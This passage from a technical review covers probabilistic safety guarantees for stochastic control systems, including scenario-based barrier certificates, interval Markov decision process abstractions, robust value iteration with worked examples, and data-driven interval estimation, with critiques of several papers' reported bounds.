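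To show safety over T steps, the certificate must be at most zero on all initial states and positive on all unsafe states. Any increase in its value at each step must be less than 1/T of the gap between its highest value on initial states and its lowest value on unsafe states. Its value therefore stays below the lowest unsafe value through all T steps, so the run never reaches an unsafe state in that time.

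To train a neural network as the certificate, Rickard and colleagues use a variant of Pick-to-Learn that builds the compression set during training. The algorithm follows the gradient for the run with the highest loss in the set. It adds another run only if that run has a higher loss and its gradient conflicts with the current one. If the final certificate still fails on some runs, the algorithm discards the compression set, counts the discarded runs towards the complexity, and starts again with the remaining runs.

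They used 1,000 runs and β = 10⁻⁵, and averaged the results over five repetitions.

| System | Bound with certificate | Bound from counting unsafe runs | Measured rate of unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 variables, always safe | 5.2% | 1.8% | 0% |
| 8 variables, always safe | 1.9% | 1.8% | not reported |
| 2 variables, sometimes unsafe | 38.8% | 4.2% | 1.1% |

The eight-dimensional certificate took 0.27 seconds to train, while the first two-dimensional one took more than two hours. Runs of the two-dimensional system approach the unsafe set before turning away, which makes a certificate harder to find. The complexity depends on this kind of difficulty and doesn't necessarily grow with the number of state variables. When some runs were unsafe, training took five hours, while counting the unsafe runs took three seconds and gave a bound about one-ninth as large.

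The advantage of counting is larger than this comparison shows, because the formula that Rickard and colleagues use for counting divides β by 1,000, which is unnecessary for a fixed system. Without this division, the ordinary binomial bound for 1,000 runs without a failure is 1.1%.

Another weakness of the certificate is that its conditions on initial and unsafe states must hold everywhere, but the algorithm checks them only at a fixed set of points. Rickard and colleagues assume that these points are dense enough. In eight dimensions, a grid with ten points per axis has 100 million points. They argue that a certificate is still valuable in itself and could later help to design a controller. For bounding the failure probability of a finished policy, however, the direct test does better in their own results.

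### Certificates for reinforcement learning policies

*PAS* (Singh and Easwaran, 2024) applies scenario optimisation to policies trained by reinforcement learning. It builds a barrier region from sampled runs of the policy, without a model of the dynamics. A state belongs to the region only if the next state is also in it with high probability. The method labels individual states as safe or unsafe and assumes that every initial state is safe. The probability it gives is over new runs of the same policy.

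Prashant and Easwaran (2026) extend this work in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*. They label whole runs instead of states, so a specification can, for example, limit a car's average speed. They also use the certificate to decide where the policy needs more training.

The policies act on camera images. A second network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and the method fits two linear barrier functions to these lists. One encloses a cautious estimate of the safe region, and the other a generous one. The method treats states between the two as tentatively unsafe, then trains the policy further from initial states that tend to lead to them.

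Prashant and Easwaran report lower and upper bounds on the violation probability, using 1,000 runs and a confidence parameter of 0.001. They tested CartPole, a standard task in which a moving cart must balance a pole, and Ant, a simulated four-legged robot.

| Task | Before further training | After targeted training | After ordinary further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 11% to 41% | 9% to 18% | 20% to 45% |
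| CartPole | 21% to 48% | 10% to 15% | 21% to 43% |

The targeted training improved both policies, but the certificate is again a poor way to measure the improvement. The probability is taken over new runs of the policy, and the method already labels each sampled run as safe or unsafe. Counting the unsafe runs among 1,000 would give an interval at most about 11 percentage points wide at 99.9% confidence, while the certificate's interval for Ant before further training is 30 points wide.

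The formula for the bounds is also unreliable. For k violations, N runs and p adjustable numbers, it gives

ε = (k + p − 1 + √(2(k + p − 1) ln(1/β)))/N.

With one adjustable number and no violations, Prashant and Easwaran's formula gives zero for any N. The scenario theorem from which they derive it instead requires (1−ε)^N ≤ β, which gives a bound of 0.7% for 1,000 runs at their confidence level. The reported bounds should therefore be recalculated from the theorem before they count as certified limits.

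### One step of an unknown system

Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, assume that neither the dynamics nor the noise distribution is known. They draw states uniformly from the safe set and observe the next state from each. They claim, with confidence 1−β, that from at least a fraction 1−α₁ of the safe set, the system will remain safe at the next step with probability at least 1−α₂. The fraction is measured under uniform sampling and the probability 1−α₂ is over one step of noise, so the guarantee does not cover whole runs.

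In the simplest version, each sample is one state and one noise value. A scenario program fits a certificate to these pairs and gives an upper bound of α₁α₂ on the probability that a new pair violates it. Therefore, at most a share α₁ of the states have a violation probability above α₂, because otherwise the overall probability would exceed α₁α₂.

Sampling several noise values per state can strengthen the claim. In a two-dimensional example, 1,000 state-noise pairs showed that 80% of states remain safe with probability at least 80%. With ten noise values for each of 1,000 states, that probability bound rose to 96%. Another version lets the safety probability vary from state to state. Wu and colleagues also correct an earlier theorem by other researchers, which was invalid because it used the same samples for both layers of a nested claim.

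The sample size depends on the number of coefficients in the certificate, although the paper describes it as independent of the state dimension. In the reported examples, the certificate is a polynomial with 2ⁿ coefficients, where n is the state dimension. With α₁ = α₂ = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶, the sample size rises from 15,053 pairs in two dimensions to 114,253 in seven, and would be about 831,000 in ten.

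A direct test takes less work for this claim too. Each pair already shows whether the next state is safe. If the next state is safe in all of 5,520 random pairs, the binomial bound gives the same guarantee in any dimension, with no polynomial to fit.

Wu and colleagues suggest applying the one-step guarantee again at every step. That works only if each new state belongs to the share 1−α₁ of states that the guarantee covers, and the dynamics may take the system outside that share. Even if every state were covered, a 95% chance of staying safe at each step would compound to only a 0.6% chance of staying safe for 100 steps.

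## Replacing the continuous system with a finite model

When an engineer checks a certificate only at random states, a run may pass through a region that was never checked. Abstraction avoids such gaps by covering the whole state space with cells, which are the states of the finite model. The method is simplest when the engineer knows the equations of motion and the noise distribution exactly.

### From cells to probability intervals

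Suppose the engineer divides the drone's 100 m corridor into pieces of 0.5 m and its speed range, from −1 to 1 m/s, into pieces of 0.1 m/s. This gives 4,000 cells. The engineer then adds a failure state, F, which is absorbing (a run never leaves it), so the probability of being in F after T steps is the probability of having failed at or before step T. To get an upper bound on the failure probability, the engineer counts every cell that overlaps the unsafe set as part of F.

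The chance of moving from one cell into another depends on where in the first cell the state lies. The engineer therefore records the smallest and the largest chance. If P(q′|x) is the probability that the next state lies in cell q′ when the current state is x, the bounds for moving from cell q to q′ are

min P(q′|x) and max P(q′|x), taken over all x in q.

In an example with a single coordinate, the next value is the current value plus zero-mean Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.05. From the left edge of the cell [0, 0.1], the next value lands in [0.1, 0.2] with probability 0.023. From the right edge, the probability is 0.477, so the interval for the transition probability between the two cells is [0.023, 0.477].

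For linear systems with Gaussian noise, Cauchi, Laurenti and colleagues (2019), in *Efficiency through Uncertainty*, showed how to compute these extremes exactly. They align the grid with the directions in which the noise components are independent, so the probability of landing in a cell becomes a product with one factor per coordinate:

∏ᵢ ½ [erf((yᵢ − lᵢ)/√2) − erf((yᵢ − uᵢ)/√2)].

Here y is the average next state, l and u are the edges of the target cell, and all three are in units of the noise's standard deviation. The logarithm of this product is concave in y, so a standard convex solver finds the maximum, and the minimum lies at a corner of the region that y can occupy.

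Nonlinear systems rarely allow such a formula. The usual alternative is to divide the noise values into regions of known probability and compute, for each region, the set of states the system can reach from the cell in one step. The lower bound for q′ is the total probability of the noise regions whose reachable set lies entirely inside q′. The upper bound is the total probability of those whose reachable set intersects q′.

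The result is an interval Markov decision process (IMDP), which has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and lower and upper bounds on each transition probability under each action. For each state and action, the lower bounds sum to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1, so at least one probability distribution satisfies them. With a fixed policy, each cell has only one action. Samari and colleagues point out that an ordinary finite abstraction then reduces to a Markov chain, and an IMDP likewise reduces to an interval Markov chain. If the policy is a neural network, the intervals must also cover every input the policy produces within a cell.

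The drone moves at most 0.1 m per step and changes speed by at most 0.07 m/s, so it can reach at most nine cells from any cell, and the model needs at most about 36,000 intervals. Stronger noise makes transitions possible between many more pairs of cells. When the coordinates of the next state are independent given the current state, the engineer can store bounds for each coordinate instead of each pair of cells. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) does this with intervals estimated from data.

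### Why the bounds hold for the real system

An abstraction is sound if, for every point in a cell, the true probabilities of moving to the other cells lie within that cell's intervals. This holds because each interval runs from the minimum to the maximum transition probability over all points in the cell. The intervals also allow distributions that no point in the cell produces, so the bounds on the violation probability are looser but still valid.

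Let p_t(x) be the true probability of failing within t steps from x, and let U_t(q) be the upper bound for cell q. Both are 1 in F and 0 elsewhere when t = 0. Suppose the bound holds for t steps. Then for any x in q,

p_{t+1}(x) ≤ Σ_{q′} P(q′|x) · U_t(q′) ≤ max_γ Σ_{q′} γ(q′) · U_t(q′) = U_{t+1}(q),

where γ ranges over all distributions that fit the intervals of q. The second inequality holds because the true distribution at x is one of them. By induction, the bound holds for every horizon. The same argument with a minimum gives the lower bound.

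### A three-state example

Robust value iteration computes these bounds step by step. Researchers describe it as a game against an imaginary adversary who picks the worst distribution inside the intervals at every step. If the policy has not been fixed, the engineer chooses an action in each cell before the adversary picks a distribution, and the calculation yields a policy along with its bound.

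Consider a model with two cells, A and B, and these intervals:

| From | To A | To B | To F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | [0.90, 0.97] | [0.03, 0.10] | 0 |
| B | [0.50, 0.70] | [0.25, 0.45] | [0.02, 0.08] |

Suilen and colleagues describe a simple rule for the adversary's choice. The adversary gives every successor its lower bound, then assigns the remaining probability, starting with the worst successor and raising each one to its upper bound until none is left.

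From B, the lower bounds sum to 0.77, which leaves 0.23 to distribute. To make failure as likely as possible, the adversary first raises F from 0.02 to 0.08, then adds the remaining 0.17 to B, bringing it to 0.42. A stays at 0.50. B cannot reach its upper bound of 0.45 because the three probabilities would then sum to more than 1. From A, the adversary picks 0.10 for B and 0.90 for A.

With these choices, the upper bounds are:

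- One step: A cannot fail, and B fails with probability 0.08.
- Two steps: A gives 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.008, and B gives 0.08 + 0.42 × 0.08 = 0.1136.
- Three steps: A gives 0.10 × 0.1136 + 0.90 × 0.008 = 0.01856.

For the lower bound, the adversary assigns the probability in the opposite order. From B, it raises A to 0.70, adds the remaining 0.03 to B for a total of 0.28, and leaves F at 0.02. From A, it assigns 0.97 to A and 0.03 to B.

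- One step: 0 for A and 0.02 for B.
- Two steps: A gives 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.0006, and B gives 0.02 + 0.28 × 0.02 = 0.0256.
- Three steps: A gives 0.03 × 0.0256 + 0.97 × 0.0006 = 0.00135.

From any point in A, the probability of failing within three steps therefore lies between about 0.0014 and 0.0186.

In this example the adversary makes the same choice every time, because B is always more dangerous than A. In general it may choose differently each time a run returns to a cell, because the real state may be at a different point in the cell. Suilen and colleagues review a result that, in an interval Markov chain, this freedom does not change the worst-case probability of reaching a set of states over an unbounded horizon.

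### The older approach: one point per cell

Earlier tools chose one representative point in each cell, built an ordinary Markov chain from the transition probabilities at those points, and added a separate error term. Suppose that moving the current state by a distance r changes the probability of any event at the next step by at most h·r. The number h is a Lipschitz constant. If no point is further than δ from its cell's representative, each step adds an error of at most hδ, so after T steps

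|true probability − model's probability| ≤ T · h · δ.

In the three-state example, the transition probabilities at the representative points might be the middle values of the intervals: 0.935 and 0.065 from A, and 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 from B. The ordinary chain with these probabilities fails within three steps with probability 0.0074. A distribution that fits the intervals can differ from the middle one by up to 0.10, so the error term after three steps is 0.30. Adding this to the failure probability gives an upper bound of about 0.31, compared with the bound of 0.0186 computed from the intervals.

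The error term is so large because it counts all displaced probability as if it turned safe runs into failed ones. In robust value iteration, moving probability from one cell to another changes the bound only in proportion to the difference between their failure probabilities, which is often small for neighbouring cells.

The older approach requires tiny cells for long horizons. For Gaussian position noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 m, h is about 8 per metre. Keeping the error to at most 0.01 over 1,200 steps would require cells about 0.002 mm wide.

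Cauchi and colleagues compared their intervals with FAUST², a tool of the older kind, on a stable two-variable system that had to stay in a square for two steps. The table shows the largest gap between their upper and lower bounds, and the error FAUST² reported, which is capped at 1.

| Cells | Gap with intervals | Error with FAUST² |
|---|---|---|
| 361 | 0.211 | 1.000 |
| 1,444 | 0.109 | 1.000 |
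| 2,601 | 0.082 | 0.995 |
| 3,721 | 0.068 | 0.832 |

The finest grid took about 66 minutes with intervals and 126 minutes with FAUST². It has 61 cells per side, compared with 19 for the coarsest grid, and its interval gap is about a third as large. The gap here therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to cell width.

### Long and unbounded horizons

Interval bounds can also become useless over a long enough horizon. In the three-state example, the upper bound from A corresponds to a failure rate of about 1.2% per step in the long run, and the lower bound to about 0.08%. After 100 steps, the failure probability lies between 7.6% and 69%. After 1,200 steps, the lower bound is 62% and the upper bound is practically 100%.

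Over an unbounded horizon both bounds reach 1, because B leads to F with probability at least 0.02 on every visit. If that lower bound were 0, the adversary could either avoid failure forever or cause it with certainty. The engineer would learn nothing from the resulting bounds of 0 and 1.

Large cells cause a similar problem for the drone. At a steady 0.5 m/s it moves 0.05 m per step and needs ten steps to cross a 0.5 m cell. It leaves the cell on the next step only if it is in the last 5 cm, so the interval for the probability of staying is [0, 1]. The model records only which cell the drone is in, so an adversary can pick a new position within the cell at every step. If it always picks a point near the back, the drone never leaves the cell, and the lower bound on the probability of reaching the landing strip is zero. It can also move the drone one cell per step by always picking a point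 near the front, which gives a speed of 5 m/s, ten times the drone's real speed.

But a long horizon does not always widen the gap. In the system that Cauchi and colleagues used for the comparison, Gaussian noise eventually pushes the state out of the square, so the upper and lower bounds on the probability of staying inside both approach zero and the gap vanishes. They also designed a policy that switches between two linear systems to reach a goal, with no time limit, without entering an unsafe region. For each grid, the gap levelled off as the horizon grew. Their model had 3,612 states, and the whole calculation took about an hour and a half.

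The older error term grows without limit as the time horizon lengthens, so FAUST² could not handle unbounded horizons. Absorbing sets, which are regions that the state never leaves once it enters, can help with this, but *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021), a survey, found no computational method for finding them in continuous systems. It presents interval models as the alternative.

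### Refining the partition

Smaller cells contain less variation, which narrows the intervals. Splitting the cell [0, 0.1] from the earlier example in half replaces the interval [0.023, 0.477] with [0.023, 0.157] for the left half and [0.157, 0.477] for the right. With cells 4 cm wide, the drone moving at 0.5 m/s would advance one or two cells at every step, so its speed in the model would lie between 0.4 and 0.8 m/s.

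An engineer can refine only some parts of the partition. Cauchi and colleagues used smaller cells in and around the goal and the unsafe region, where the failure probability changes most from one cell to the next. A general procedure computes both bounds, stops if the gap between them is small enough everywhere, and otherwise refines the partition and repeats.

This procedure may never stop. Gracia and Lahijanian (2026) proved in *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* that the bounds converge to the true probability if the set of distributions available to the adversary shrinks to a single distribution as the cells shrink to points. Intervals based on exact minima and maxima, such as those for linear systems with Gaussian noise, have this property. Intervals computed from reachable sets may lack it if the dynamics can stretch a set of states. Gracia and Lahijanian constructed a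 system for which these intervals give bounds of 0 and 1 from some starting state, however fine the uniform grid is.

This is because the target cells shrink too. The reachable set may still straddle the boundary between two cells, however small the starting cell and the noise region are. It then lies entirely inside neither cell, so it adds its full probability to both upper bounds and nothing to either lower bound.

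### Set-valued and multi-interval models

Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, illustrate the problem with a small example. There are six cells in a row, and the noise falls in one of five regions, each with probability 1/5. From the starting cell, the first noise region leads to cell 1 or 2, the second to cell 2 or 3, and so on up to the fifth, which leads to cell 5 or 6. The probability of moving to any given cell therefore has a lower bound of zero and an upper bound of 1/5 for the two end cells and 2/5 for the others.

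Suppose cells 5 and 6 are unsafe. The intervals allow the probability of entering them to be as low as 0 or as high as 3/5. But the fifth noise region always leads to one of these cells, the fourth may, and the other three never do, so the true probability is between 1/5 and 2/5.

A multi-interval model recovers this by adding bounds for groups of cells, such as "cell 5 or 6". The engineer has to choose the groups, which may overlap. Finding the adversary's best choice now requires solving a linear program for every cell and action at every step, instead of applying the simple rule above.

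A set-valued model instead keeps the noise regions separate. Each region c has its known probability P(c), and the adversary only decides which cell in that region's reachable set the state enters. The upper bound on failure becomes

U_{t+1}(q) = Σ_c P(c) · max U_t(q′), with the maximum over the cells q′ that the reachable set touches.

This needs only a search through a short list of cells. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, for the same partitions of states and noise, the set-valued bounds are at least as tight as those of any multi-interval model, whatever groups the engineer chooses. Their 2026 paper adds that the set-valued bounds converge to the true probability under refinement, because the adversary can move probability only within reachable sets that shrink with the cells. In a heating problem with one variable and 20 time steps, eight rounds of refinement reduced the set-valued gap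 to 2%, while the interval gap did not improve.

The 2025 experiments cover two wheeled robots that must reach a goal safely and a heating system that must stay within a safe temperature range. The table shows the gap between the upper and lower bounds, averaged over the cells.

| System | Cells | Noise regions | IMDP | Multi-interval | Set-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, 2 variables | 901 | 145 | 0.156 | 0.099 | 0.083 |
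| Robot, 2 variables | 5,626 | 145 | 0.048 | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| Robot, 3 variables | 27,001 | 37 | 0.885 | 0.740 | 0.558 |
| Robot, 3 variables | 27,001 | 101 | 0.497 | timed out | 0.260 |
| Heating, 4 rooms | 20,737 | 257 | 0.150 | 0.102 | 0.021 |

The heating test is the closest to checking a finished policy, because its controller was a fixed look-up table. Over 15 time steps, the average guaranteed probability of staying safe rose from 85.7% with intervals to 97.5% with the set-valued model. In simulation, practically every run stayed safe. For the robot with three variables and 101 noise regions, the average guaranteed success probability rose from 48% to 71%, still far below the success rate of about 90% in simulation.

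The improvement can require more time and memory. Value iteration for the four rooms took 1.1 minutes with intervals, 6.8 with the set-valued model and 110 with the multi-interval one. The set-valued model also used almost three times as much memory as the intervals. But for the robot with two variables and the finest grid, the set-valued model was the fastest, at 4.5 minutes against 17 for intervals. Gracia and Lahijanian ran everything in MATLAB. Faster software exists for IMDPs, so the intervals would run faster in practice.

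### Specifications with memory

Some requirements depend on what happened earlier in the run. In another example from the 2026 paper, a cart must reach a charging station within 60 steps without hitting an obstacle, and if it drives through water, it must dry itself on a carpet before charging. The cart's current cell does not show whether it is wet, because that depends on the cells it passed through earlier.

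An automaton supplies the missing memory by changing state according to the label of each cell the run enters. For the cart, it needs the states "dry", "wet", "done" and "failed". Entering water changes "dry" to "wet", the carpet changes it back, and arriving at the station leads to "done" only from "dry". The engineer pairs every cell with every automaton state and copies the transition intervals to the pairs, since the current automaton state and the next cell's label determine the next automaton state. Robust value iteration on the pairs then bounds the probability of reaching "done". The pairing multiplies the number of cells by the number of automaton states, which in the worst case grows exponentially with the length of the specification.

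Requirements that never end, such as returning to the charging station again and again, are harder. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) show in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* that the right method depends on whether the IMDP is stable, their term for one in which every transition either is impossible or has a lower bound above zero. In a stable IMDP, the adversary can make a possible transition unlikely but cannot remove it. Gaussian noise that acts on every coordinate gives a stable model when the engineer uses exact minima as the lower bounds, whereas intervals from reachable sets often have lower bounds of zero.

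The standard method for ordinary Markov decision processes also works for stable models. It finds the states from which success is certain, then computes the probability of reaching them. It can also use a compact type of nondeterministic automaton, as long as the automaton's choices can be resolved during the run without changing the probability of success in an ordinary Markov decision process.

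For unstable models, this method can give the wrong answer. In an example by Bahmani and colleagues, the best chance of reaching a state where success is certain is 1/3, but a policy that always takes the same action satisfies the specification with probability at least 2/3. The adversary can keep the run out of such states only by returning it to a state that the run must visit repeatedly to satisfy the specification. Unstable models therefore require a full game analysis, with either a deterministic automaton, which can be exponentially larger, or an automaton whose nondeterministic choices can be resolved from the past alone, whatever the opponent does.

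Value iteration also needs a safe stopping rule when the horizon is unbounded. Starting from zero, it approaches the probability from below, so stopping early gives a cautious estimate of success but understates the probability of failure. A second iteration that starts from 1 may not converge to the true probability. In an example from Bahmani and colleagues, it stays at 1 forever while the iteration from below converges to 0.1. They multiply the upper values by a factor slightly below 1 at each step, which makes the two iterations converge to the same value. The reported success probability is then never too high, and a factor closer to 1 makes it more accurate.

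Their other algorithm avoids this approximation. It fixes the adversary's choices, solves a linear program for the best policy against them, updates the choices and repeats until nothing improves. On a drone model with 1,600 states, it converged after about five rounds. They ran both algorithms on stable models of a drone and a spacecraft with up to 7,200 states and 14.9 million transitions. Specifications that combined a permanent goal with permanent safety were among the slowest to check.

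## Estimating the finite model from data

An engineer who knows the noise distribution can calculate the transition probabilities of a finite model. Often, though, the engineer has only recordings of the noise, such as a few thousand measured gusts. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2023) estimates intervals for the transition probabilities from such recordings. The finite model then depends on random samples, so any bound computed from it again needs a confidence parameter.

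### Shifting the noise to a target point

Their systems are linear, with known equations:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + q + w(t),

where q is a known disturbance and w is noise from a fixed but unknown distribution. Each action has a target point d, usually the centre of a cell. Wherever the state is, the controller picks the input that would lead exactly to d if there were no noise. The next state is therefore d + w, and its distribution is the same from every point in the starting cell. The intervals only have to allow for sampling error, not for the position inside the cell.

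An action is available in a cell only if the permitted inputs can reach the target d from every point of that cell. A motor that controls only acceleration cannot set position and velocity independently in one step, so Badings and colleagues combine two steps into one. The method still needs strong actuators. The corridor drone's motors can shift its position by only 5 mm either way in two steps, so no action would be available in any of its 0.5 m cells. The method also designs its own controller to send every point of a cell to the same target, which a given neural network would not do.

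To estimate the transition probabilities for one action, the engineer adds each of the N recorded noise values to d and counts how many of the resulting points land in each cell. The engineer uses the same N values for every action. If 320 of 3,200 points land in a cell, the point estimate of the probability of moving to that cell is 10%.

### The scenario program behind the intervals

Badings and colleagues derive an interval around this estimate from a scenario program whose single variable, λ, scales the cell about its centre. They find the smallest λ at which the scaled cell contains every sample, then discard the sample on its boundary, shrink the cell to fit the rest, and repeat.

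Suppose 2,880 of the 3,200 samples lie outside the real cell. After all 2,880 are discarded, the scaled cell fits inside the real one, so a lower bound on its probability also holds for the real cell. After only 2,879 discards, the scaled cell still reaches the nearest outside sample, so it contains the real cell and gives an upper bound. The theorem of Romao and colleagues on discarded samples bounds the probability of both scaled cells. Applying it requires only the number of discards, so the engineer can count samples instead of solving an optimisation problem.

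If m samples land in the cell, the lower limit p and the upper limit p′ are the solutions of

Σ_{i=m}^{N} C(N,i) pⁱ(1−p)^{N−i} = β/(2N) and Σ_{i=0}^{m} C(N,i) p′ⁱ(1−p′)^{N−i} = β/(2N).

The 2 splits β between the two limits. The N is needed because the theorem requires the number of discards to be fixed in advance, but here it depends on the data. Badings and colleagues therefore apply the theorem to all N possible numbers and add up the error probabilities.

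Dividing β by N is unnecessary here because the engineer drew the cell before seeing the samples, so the number of samples inside it is binomial. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the same two equations as the scenario interval, but with β/2 on the right. For 320 samples out of 3,200 and β = 7.86 × 10⁻⁹, the scenario interval runs from 6.7% to 14.1% and the Clopper–Pearson interval from 7.2% to 13.4%. Badings and colleagues found that their scenario intervals were slightly wider than Hoeffding's when about half of the samples landed in the cell. The division by N explains this, because Clopper–Pearson intervals, which omit it, always lie inside Hoeffding's.

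### One confidence level for the whole model

A bound computed from the finite model relies on every interval in the model being correct. By the union bound, the probability that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of their error probabilities. The union bound doesn't require independence, so the engineer can reuse the same samples for every interval. Because the guarantee covers all the intervals simultaneously, the engineer can also use them to choose the policy without a further correction.

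Each action needs one interval for every cell where the system might land. On a uniform grid, many of these intervals are identical, because only the position of the landing cell relative to the target point matters. With rᵢ cells along axis i, the number of distinct intervals is

∏ᵢ (2rᵢ − 1) + number of actions,

where the last term covers the probability of leaving the grid under each action.

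In the largest test, a satellite has to dock with another within 16 steps while avoiding a third. The system has six state variables. The grid has 11 × 23 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 158,125 cells, and there are as many actions as cells. The formula gives 6.36 million distinct intervals, compared with 25 billion if every pair of action and cell had its own. For an overall confidence of 95%, each interval can therefore have β = 0.05/6.36 million, or 7.86 × 10⁻⁹.

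With 3,200 noise samples, the model had 339 million transitions. Computing the intervals took five minutes, and writing the model to disk and solving it took another 36 minutes. With 20,000 samples, the model grew to 560 million transitions and exceeded the computer's 64 GB of memory.

To reduce the size of the model, Badings and colleagues also solved the problem one step at a time, merging landing cells with similar success probabilities and assigning each group the lowest probability in it. This method could handle both sample sizes. With 3,200 samples and merging, the guaranteed success probability was 0.56, compared with 0.74 in simulation. The position inside a cell has no effect here, so the gap comes from the width of the intervals and from the merging.

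Merging groups does not lower the 95% confidence, because the interval for a merged group is the sum of the original intervals and so is correct whenever they are. The paper counts the merged intervals separately, which is too pessimistic. With eight combined steps and the paper's typical choice of 100 groups, counting this way would give an overall confidence below 1% for the same β.

### Why point estimates overstate safety

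In a second test, Badings and colleagues compared intervals with point estimates on a simulated drone with six state variables, which had to reach a goal through turbulence within 64 steps without hitting an obstacle. For sample sizes from 25 to 12,800, they built a model of each kind, derived a policy from each, and simulated 10,000 flights. The policies from point estimates succeeded much less often than their models predicted. The policies from intervals always did at least as well as guaranteed, and with 3,200 or more samples the guaranteed probability of success exceeded the required 0.75.

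Small samples often miss rare dangers. If a move hits an obstacle with probability 3%, there is a 47% chance that 25 samples of the move include no collision. The optimisation makes this worse because it picks the action that looks best among many, which favours actions whose risks the sample understates.

However, the drone test does not certify the guarantees. It used β = 0.01 for each interval, and there are 25,515 actions. Even with only one interval per action, the error probabilities would add up to about 255, so the union bound gives no confidence in the whole model. The result is experimental evidence that such intervals are conservative.

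In a docking problem with four state variables, the guaranteed success probability rose from 0.44 with 25 samples to 0.98 with 1,600, while practically every simulated run succeeded. With ten times the noise variance, the guaranteed probability rose from 0.19 to 0.62, and the simulated success rates were between 0.59 and 0.65. A comparison method, which plans a fixed sequence of inputs directly from sampled noise, predicted a success probability of 0.40 in the noisier case but achieved 0.19.

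### Cells that no sample reached

If none of the N samples lands in a cell, Badings and colleagues set the probability of moving there to zero. Their interval formula does not justify this, because its upper limit p′ is still positive. The limit solves (1−p′)^N = β/(2N), which gives 0.0085 for the satellite with 3,200 samples. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit would be 0.0060.

The rule keeps the model small. The drone's model has 1.2 million cell-action pairs, each with 25,516 possible successors. Keeping every successor would give it 31 billion transitions instead of about 24 million.

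The rule also keeps the bounds informative. Suppose the samples for an action fall evenly into ten safe cells, 320 in each. The ten lower limits add up to 67%, so the adversary can distribute the other 33%. Under the rule, it must assign that 33% to the same ten cells. If every unseen cell could receive up to 0.85%, the adversary could assign all 33% to 39 unseen unsafe cells, and the model would allow a 33% chance of failure at every step.

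But the 95% confidence no longer follows from the theorem. The satellite's noise is Gaussian, so every cell has a positive probability and an interval of exactly zero is wrong. The error is negligible for most cells, but the total probability of the missed cells may not be. In the drone test, the average number of successors found per pair was 7.7 with 25 samples, fewer than half of the 19.3 found with 3,200 and the 19.5 found with 12,800.

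If the engineer knows a hard limit on the noise, the model can safely assign probability zero to cells beyond it. Otherwise, a single transition to the failure state can soundly represent all unseen cells. The compression bound limits the probability of this transition. One sample from each occupied cell, such as the one nearest the cell's centre, is enough to reproduce the list of occupied cells, so k in this bound is the number of occupied cells.

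With 19 occupied cells, 3,200 samples and the satellite's β, the unseen cells have a total probability of at most 1.9%. Over the drone's 32 combined steps, this bound could reduce the guaranteed success probability by almost half. With 12,800 samples and 20 occupied cells, the bound falls to 0.5% per step, or about 15% over the whole flight.

### When the dynamics are unknown too

*Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to nonlinear systems whose equations may be unknown. The next state is f(x,u) + w, where x is the current state, u the input and w the noise. The engineer must be able to evaluate f without noise, sample the noise separately, and supply a Lipschitz constant L for f. Without noise, an input that takes x to x′ therefore takes any state within distance r of x to within L·r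 of x′.

The method divides each cell into small boxes called voxels. For each voxel, it looks for an input that provably takes the whole voxel into a target region around the centre of another cell. This region replaces the target point, so the exact position before the noise acts is no longer known. The method shifts the entire region by each noise sample. As with reachable sets under known noise, shifted regions completely inside a landing cell count towards the lower limit, and all those that touch it count towards the upper limit. Both limits use Clopper–Pearson with β/2.

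The paper compares these intervals with scenario intervals on three systems, each with two state variables. The table shows the guaranteed probability of safely reaching the goal from one starting state, with no time limit.

| System | Clopper–Pearson, N = 1,000 | Scenario, N = 1,000 | Clopper–Pearson, N = 10,000 | Scenario, N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.343 | 0.203 | 0.761 | 0.732 |
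| Oscillator | 0.225 | 0.149 | 0.471 | 0.437 |
| Car parking | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.572 | 0.490 |

The guarantees also depend on the size of the target regions. A larger region makes more actions available but leaves the next state less certain. In the tests, the regions could be between 1.5 and 3 times as wide as a cell. When Nazeri and colleagues limited them to the width of a cell, the guarantees with 10,000 samples fell to 0.224 for the car and zero for the other two systems.

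Learning f takes far more data than learning the noise. In these tests, the grids of states and inputs required about 12 to 32 million noise-free evaluations per system, compared with 10,000 noise samples.

A physical machine does not allow noise-free evaluations. Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, therefore use only records of a state, an input and the noisy next state. They assume that, under the same noise value, changing the state from x to x′ and the input from u to u′ moves the next state by at most

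L_X |x − x′| + L_U |u − u′|.

A box around the recorded next state, with a radius from this formula, contains every point the system could have reached from elsewhere in the cell under the same noise, even though the engineer never learns the noise value. Counting these boxes gives the intervals.

In the test, a car with two state variables had to reach a goal through a maze-like space. The model was built from 200 million records in 72 minutes and had 144 cells and 8,199 transitions. Without voxels, the guarantee was uninformative because every lower limit was zero. The car's next position is its current position plus a movement, so L_X is at least 1, each box is at least as wide as a cell, and no box fits inside a landing cell.

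With nine voxels per cell, the boxes could shrink to between a third and two thirds of a cell's width, and the guarantees became informative. But the data must cover every combination of voxel and input. With 1,296 voxels and 121 inputs, 200 million records provide only about 1,300 for each combination.

The stated overall confidence of 95% is too high. Nazeri and colleagues set β to 0.05/10,000 because the final model has fewer than 10,000 transitions. But they first compute intervals for all 121 inputs in each voxel and keep the input that looks best. A union bound that accounts for this choice must cover about 23 million intervals, which would make each one roughly 30% wider.

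Both methods also depend on the Lipschitz constants. If the true function changes faster than the engineer assumed, the boxes are too small and β does not account for the error. Nazeri and colleagues point to ways of estimating the constants from data, but these need further assumptions about how smooth the system is.

### One policy for many environments

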